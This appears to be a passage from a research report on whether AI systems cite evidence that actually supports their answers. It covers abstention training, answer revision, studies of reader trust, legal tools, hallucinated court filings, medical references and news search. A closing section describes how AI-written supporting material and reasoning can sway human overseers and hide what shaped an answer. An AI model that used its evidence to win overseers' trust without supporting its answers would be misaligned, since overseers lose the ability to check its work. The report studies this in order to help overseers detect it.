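| Training reward | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
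| None (original model) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 38.7% | 55.3% |
| Right or wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Abstention above error | 44.4% | 18.8% | 34.9% | 11.5% |
| KARL | – | – | 42.7% | 16.7% |

With documents provided, rewarding abstention more than wrong answers lowered the share of right answers by 7.8 points and wrong answers by 28.9 points, compared with the right-or-wrong reward. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does more than about 0.27 times as much harm as a right answer does good. KARL's paper describes reducing hallucination without losing accuracy. That held here compared with the original model, but KARL's share of right answers was 13.6 points lower than with right-or-wrong training.

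The severity of the trap depends on the details of training. When Wei and colleagues tested a model trained with their reward on NQ without documents, it answered 43.8% of questions correctly and 30.9% incorrectly, so it abstained much less than in KARL's version of the test.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward that search agents get for abstaining. The reward is higher on questions that the model is unlikely to get right, and lower when the model has been refusing too often.

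None of these abstention rewards grades the evidence. A model that answers "198" and quotes the enrolment sentence would earn full marks.

### Checking and revising the answer

A system can also check a finished answer and correct it, but revision can damage what was already right. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, measured both effects on questions about financial reports. They divided each expected answer into the facts it had to state, then counted how many missed facts each method recovered and how many correct ones it damaged:

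| Method | Missed facts recovered | Correct facts damaged | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general check | 8.1% | 6.7% | 1 |
| Majority vote of three checks | 9.8% | 5.5% | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification (asks separate questions about the draft) | 11.7% | 4.8% | 4.00 |
| RARR (compares claims with evidence and makes small edits) | 13.8% | 2.4% | 3.58 |
| Calibrated Answer Repair | 14.6% | 2.1% | 1.54 |

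The Calibrated Answer Repair method estimates whether a draft is worth revising, chooses what to check and limits what the model may change. It needs labelled examples from the same kind of task.

If m is the share of facts that the draft missed, f the share of those that a method recovers, and d the share of correct facts that it damages, the expected gain is

gain = mf − (1 − m)d

This is positive only when m is greater than d/(f + d). At the average rates in the table, one general check helps only if the draft missed more than 45% of the facts. If the draft missed 20%, the check would make the answer worse by about 3.7 percentage points, while Calibrated Answer Repair would improve it by about 1.2 points. That method still left about 85% of the missed facts unrepaired.

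A general check often fails because it looks for a number without checking what the number means. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a draft swapped two figures from a financial table. The checker found both figures in the report and approved the draft. *VERGE* (2026), which extracts symptoms from clinical notes, had a similar problem. Its checker sent back 367 of 4,033 claims for revision, and these cited real text for the wrong clinical claim much more often than they cited invented text. After up to five rounds, 59 of the 367 (16%) were still unresolved.

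Whether a model revises a claim can depend on what the check finds. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested 33 unsupported claims by a Qwen model. The model corrected all 33 when it received evidence against them, but changed none when the check returned no information. In a separate experiment with automatic checks, 21 of 64 final claims were unsupported. Checking reduced errors by 10 without making any correct answer wrong.

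*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, notes that a model checking its own draft still relies on the same knowledge that produced it. Huang also warns that even a well-supported edit can change what the original answer meant.

A system can delete doubtful claims instead of revising them. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes conformal factuality, which splits an answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. The method uses labelled examples to set the threshold so that, for instance, at least 90% of answers contain no unsupported claim. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies this to questions that require several facts, with targets of 90% and 95%. The guarantee holds on average over similar questions.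 A system could meet it by deleting every claim, so users also need to know how many claims remain.

Withdrawing claims can do more harm than good when the evidence supports them only indirectly. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested rules that replaced a fact-checking system's verdict with "not enough information" when the system couldn't ground it in evidence. On claims about Wikipedia content, the rules removed no correct verdicts. On real-world claims, where the verdict often requires an inference, they removed more correct verdicts than they added.

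### The trial report under each remedy

Suppose again that a model correctly answers "198" when asked how many patients completed the trial, but quotes "The trial enrolled 212 patients." The methods would deal with this mistake differently:

| Remedy | Would it catch or prevent the wrong quotation? |
|---|---|
| Selecting evidence first | Yes, if the model selects the completion sentence. If it selects only the enrolment sentence, it may answer "212" or take "198" from the surrounding text. |
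| Forcing exact quotations | No. The quotation is already exact. |
| FullCite's replacement of inexact quotations | No, for the same reason. |
| SelfCite's reward | Probably, if the completion sentence is among the sampled citations and the model doesn't already know the figure. |
| Reward for evidence when the answer is right | It would favour an attempt that cited the completion sentence, but only during training. |
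| Reward for abstention | No. The answer is right. |
| Revision after a check against the whole report | No. The report confirms that 198 patients completed the trial. |
| Revision after a check against the quotation | Yes, if the checker notices that enrolling in a trial is different from completing it. |
| Withdrawing unsupported claims | Only if the system checks the claim against the quotation. It would then delete a correct answer. |

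Once the check against the quotation catches the mistake, the system could delete "198", but that would discard the answer because of a fault in its evidence. Searching the report for a better quotation would keep the answer and might find the completion sentence. Zhang and colleagues' search for missing evidence in medical guidelines suggests that this would often work.

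## How does wrong evidence affect trust?

Wrong evidence makes it harder to tell which of a model's answers to trust. If a model often gives bad evidence for right answers, a reader who finds a fault in the evidence learns little about whether the answer is right. But many readers never look at the evidence, and people in one experiment trusted answers slightly more when the answers had citations.

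### The case that wrong evidence matters little

People usually ask a question because they want the answer. A doctor who asks for a drug's maximum dose and gets the right figure will prescribe safely even if the model cites the wrong page. In the invented trial report, 198 is still the correct number of patients who completed the trial when the model quotes the sentence about enrolment. People trust pocket calculators, which offer no evidence, because calculators have a good record. If a model is right often enough, its record might be reason enough to trust it too.

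The faults in a model's evidence may also be minor. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the support missing from models' quotations was elsewhere in the guideline sections the models had read. Insisting on good evidence can also make answers worse, as when FullCite's requirements lowered a model's score on biomedical yes-or-no questions. A developer could reasonably decide to work on accuracy first.

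This argument works for someone who already knows that the answer is right, such as an evaluator with an answer key. Readers without a key may know that 90% of a model's answers are right, but they don't know which ones are wrong. Evidence could help them find the wrong answers, but only if the evidence for right answers is usually sound. Nobody needs evidence from a calculator, because its errors are too rare to be worth looking for.

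### What a failed check tells a reader

In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right. Each model's evidence supports 10 of its 100 wrong answers, and a reader checks all the evidence without error. In the table, the evidence supports 95% of one model's right answers but only 44% of the other's, which is close to the share that Oumi found for correct AI Overviews.

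| | 95% of right answers supported | 44% of right answers supported |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass the check | 855 | 396 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 10 | 10 |
| Right answers that fail | 45 | 504 |
| Wrong answers that fail | 90 | 90 |
| Chance that an answer is right if it passes | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Chance that an answer is right if it fails | 33% | 85% |

The last row comes from

chance of a right answer after a failed check = r(1 − a)/[r(1 − a) + (1 − r)(1 − b)]

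where r is the share of answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that the evidence supports, and b is the share of wrong answers that it supports. For the first model this is 0.045/0.135, or 33%, and for the second it is 0.504/0.594, or 85%.

Before checking, the reader was 90% confident in every answer. A failed check is a strong reason to doubt the first model's answer, but it barely changes the reader's confidence in the second's. To find 90 errors by investigating every failure, a reader would have to look into 135 of the first model's answers and 594 of the second's. Bad evidence for right answers therefore does harm by making the wrong answers harder to find.

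Someone who used only the answers that passed the check would be nearly as safe with the second model as with the first, but would get 406 answers instead of 865. Wrong evidence therefore arguably reduces usefulness more than safety, but only if readers discard the answers that fail. Few people would keep doing that when those answers are right 85% of the time.

A passed check also means less if the evidence often supports wrong answers. If the evidence supported 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, an answer that passed would have a 91% chance of being right, only slightly more than the original 90%. This can happen when a model takes a false answer from a web page and cites that page, as GopherCite did when it answered that Red Bull gives you wings.

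### Whether citations raise trust

The calculation assumes that readers check. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, studied people who could check if they wanted to. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people online. Each person asked a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, people saw no citations, one per answer or five per answer. The citations came either from a web search for the answer or, at random, from other participants' questions.

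Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. Having any citation raised trust by a statistically significant but small amount, less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the paper's results support this only weakly. In the main analysis, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and the effect of random ones was 0.27 points smaller, or about 0.13. The only direct comparison with uncited answers is for answers whose random citations participants had checked. These scored 7.55 for trust and uncited answers scored 7.73, a difference that was not significant.

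The experiment's design gives a better reason to think that irrelevant citations can raise trust. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and its web address appeared only when the participant hovered over it. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. In the rest, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one, so any trust it added can't have depended on its relevance. The gap of 0.27 points may therefore partly reflect chance differences between the groups. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes such differences look more significant than they are.

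Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser to look things up and make plans. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel a need to check them. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used, which can expose a misquotation but not an error in the source itself.

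### What happens when people check

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. They checked ChatGPT's references most, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12% of the time. Participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, and their satisfaction stayed high even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

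Ding, Facciani and colleagues found that participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. This is a correlation, which Ding and colleagues attribute to people checking the answers they already doubt. Moving the mouse over a citation number revealed only a web address, so participants could count as having checked a citation without reading any of the source. Participants who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot any less on later questions.

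According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that people who verified sources were better at judging when to rely on an AI system's answer, though some still relied on wrong answers. Its review of earlier work also reports that people often ignore links to outside pages and engage more with evidence they can open within the answer, for example from a dropdown button.

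The best evidence that citations can improve judgment comes from a study of a chatbot that analyses data. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (November 2026) describes citations that connect each claim to the analysis behind it and show the steps and results in a small window. In one online experiment, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, participants rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with the program's code or no explanation.

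Trust therefore moved in the right direction for both kinds of claim, whereas a bracketed number can raise trust in any answer. Trust probably moved this way because the evidence was easy to open and showed the steps that had produced the claim. A chatbot that adds links after writing its answer can make evidence easy to open, but those links can't show how it produced the answer.

### Legal research tools

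In law, the citation is part of the work. A brief that states the law correctly but cites the wrong case gives the judge no authority for its claim, so the argument that only the answer matters is weak here. Magesh and colleagues, who count such misgrounded answers as hallucinations, put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
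|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The last column combines false answers with misgrounded ones. "Incomplete" covers refusals and correct answers without citations.

Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. Describing a dispute over the online game Second Life, the tool presented a promise by the defendant as the court's ruling. A link to either case would work, so a lawyer would have to read the opinion to find the mistake.

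Magesh and colleagues also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect the tool adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases marked as bad law. If so, readers don't see the evidence for the claims most likely to be false.

These results describe the products of early 2024. The study does not cover the second-generation tool that LexisNexis released after the researchers had tested the first. People still cite the rates for the older products, partly because a journal published the study in 2025. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave 17–33% as the hallucination rate of legal research systems.

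### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced hallucinated material. This material is usually a fake citation but can also be another kind of AI-generated argument (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The database had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). On October 12, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). Voss reported 1,598 US cases for June, but that was probably the worldwide total if it came from the same database, since the US count was lower than that in October. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

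New cases appear to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the total large.

The recent figures will probably rise, because cases reach the database late. Bloomberg Government reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) that the database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from 2,334 leaves 944 cases from before 2026, so about a quarter of those were added later. If late additions are still mainly from the most recent months, the true decline is smaller than it looks.

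The database also includes only errors that somebody noticed. A false description of a real case is harder to notice than an invented case, and can survive even a correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying its citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. The corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

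### Medical and scientific references

SourceCheckup is an automated test of whether sources support the medical statements that cite them. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used it on seven models, with 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50–90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, though an unsupported statement may still be true.

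An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), found that the automated judgments agreed with a consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. Models without web access gave working links only 40–70% of the time. GPT-4 with search didn't invent links, but nearly half of its responses weren't fully supported.

In 2026, Shin and colleagues had three newer models search the web and write 270 reviews of cardiology research, according to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026). They then compared all 8,050 references with PubMed, an index of medical papers. They found problems in 11.5% of the references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% of those from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three companies have since released newer models.

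Only 0.6% of the problems were fabricated papers. In 77%, the reference gave a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article. Yesil Science describes these as real papers cited for claims they don't contain, but the model may have described the right paper and attached the wrong number. The results therefore can't be compared with SourceCheckup's, which concern whether a source supports a statement.

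Wrong numbers are also much easier to catch, because software can look each one up. In a sample of 270 references, an automated check found 60 of the 62 that had problems and wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the others.

Even a real source that supports the claim may be a poor basis for a medical decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats as separate questions whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A small study of healthy young adults might fully support a statement about a drug's safety and still be the wrong evidence for treating an elderly patient.

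Invented references are also reaching published research. In an analysis led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, about 1 in 277 PubMed-indexed papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 2,828 in 2023 (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026)). The share is still under 0.4%, but it rose tenfold in about three years. As with court filings, wider use of AI could explain the rise even if newer models fabricate less.

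A survey in *GhostCite* (2026) suggests why journals miss fake references. Of 30 peer reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Of 75 researchers who use AI, 13 cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. The samples are small, and people may be reluctant to admit such habits.

### News and consulting

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Gemini and two versions of Grok (Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

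The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Some invented links, and some cited copies of articles on other sites. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee accurate citations.

A citation to a copy of an article can support every word of a claim and still credit the wrong publisher, so checking citation correctness alone would miss this error. The answer in this test was the source itself, so the test can't measure how often tools pair a right answer with wrong evidence. It covers tools from early 2025, such as Grok-2 and a test version of Grok-3, and provides little evidence about current ones.

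Consulting firms have had similar trouble. In June, Hale (2026) wrote in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a report on AI by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG was full of AI hallucinations. The article also included a warning from GPTZero that citation hallucinations are rising. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it benefits from concern about the problem.

Amartya Kumar and Riya Nalwa of the Oryx Centre checked 194 citations in 30 AI-written research briefings by hand. Kumar reports in On Line Opinion's *Not wrong. Just untraceable* (2026) that 50 were sound, 95 were broken, 17 led to real sources that said something different, and one had no link. For the other 31, they could not establish whether the source supported the claim. Kumar worries most about these, because a reader who follows a broken link at least discovers the problem. An unverifiable citation can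 pass from one briefing to the next and seem better established each time.

### Overseeing AI by reading its evidence

People who supervise AI systems often rely on evidence that an AI system selected or wrote. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants decided whether to accept AI-generated answers, 70% of which were right. Some were given the source document as a PDF, some were given passages retrieved from it, and some were given supporting information written by a language model. Those given the language model's information accepted more answers and trusted the AI that wrote the answers more.

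Across all three groups, participants who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57). Their trust in the supporting information was unrelated to how many answers they accepted (0.06). This suggests that supporting material can influence an overseer through the general impression it gives of the AI, as well as through its content. A model's written reasoning carries a similar risk because it can leave out what influenced the answer.

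Overseers can avoid this by reading the sources, but that takes time. Of the three legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested, Westlaw's wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, so its users had the most to check. If an overseer has time to check only some answers, choosing them at random would at least give a fair estimate of how often the evidence fails.

Kumar proposes printing the result of each check beside the claim, including "not established" when a check was inconclusive. Later readers would not have to repeat the checks, and could tell checked citations from unchecked ones.

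Before relying on a system's evidence, an overseer could take a sample of questions with known answers and measure how often the evidence supports the system's right answers and how often it supports its wrong ones. If the two rates are close, reading the evidence will do little to reveal errors, and the overseer needs a source that the system did not choose.
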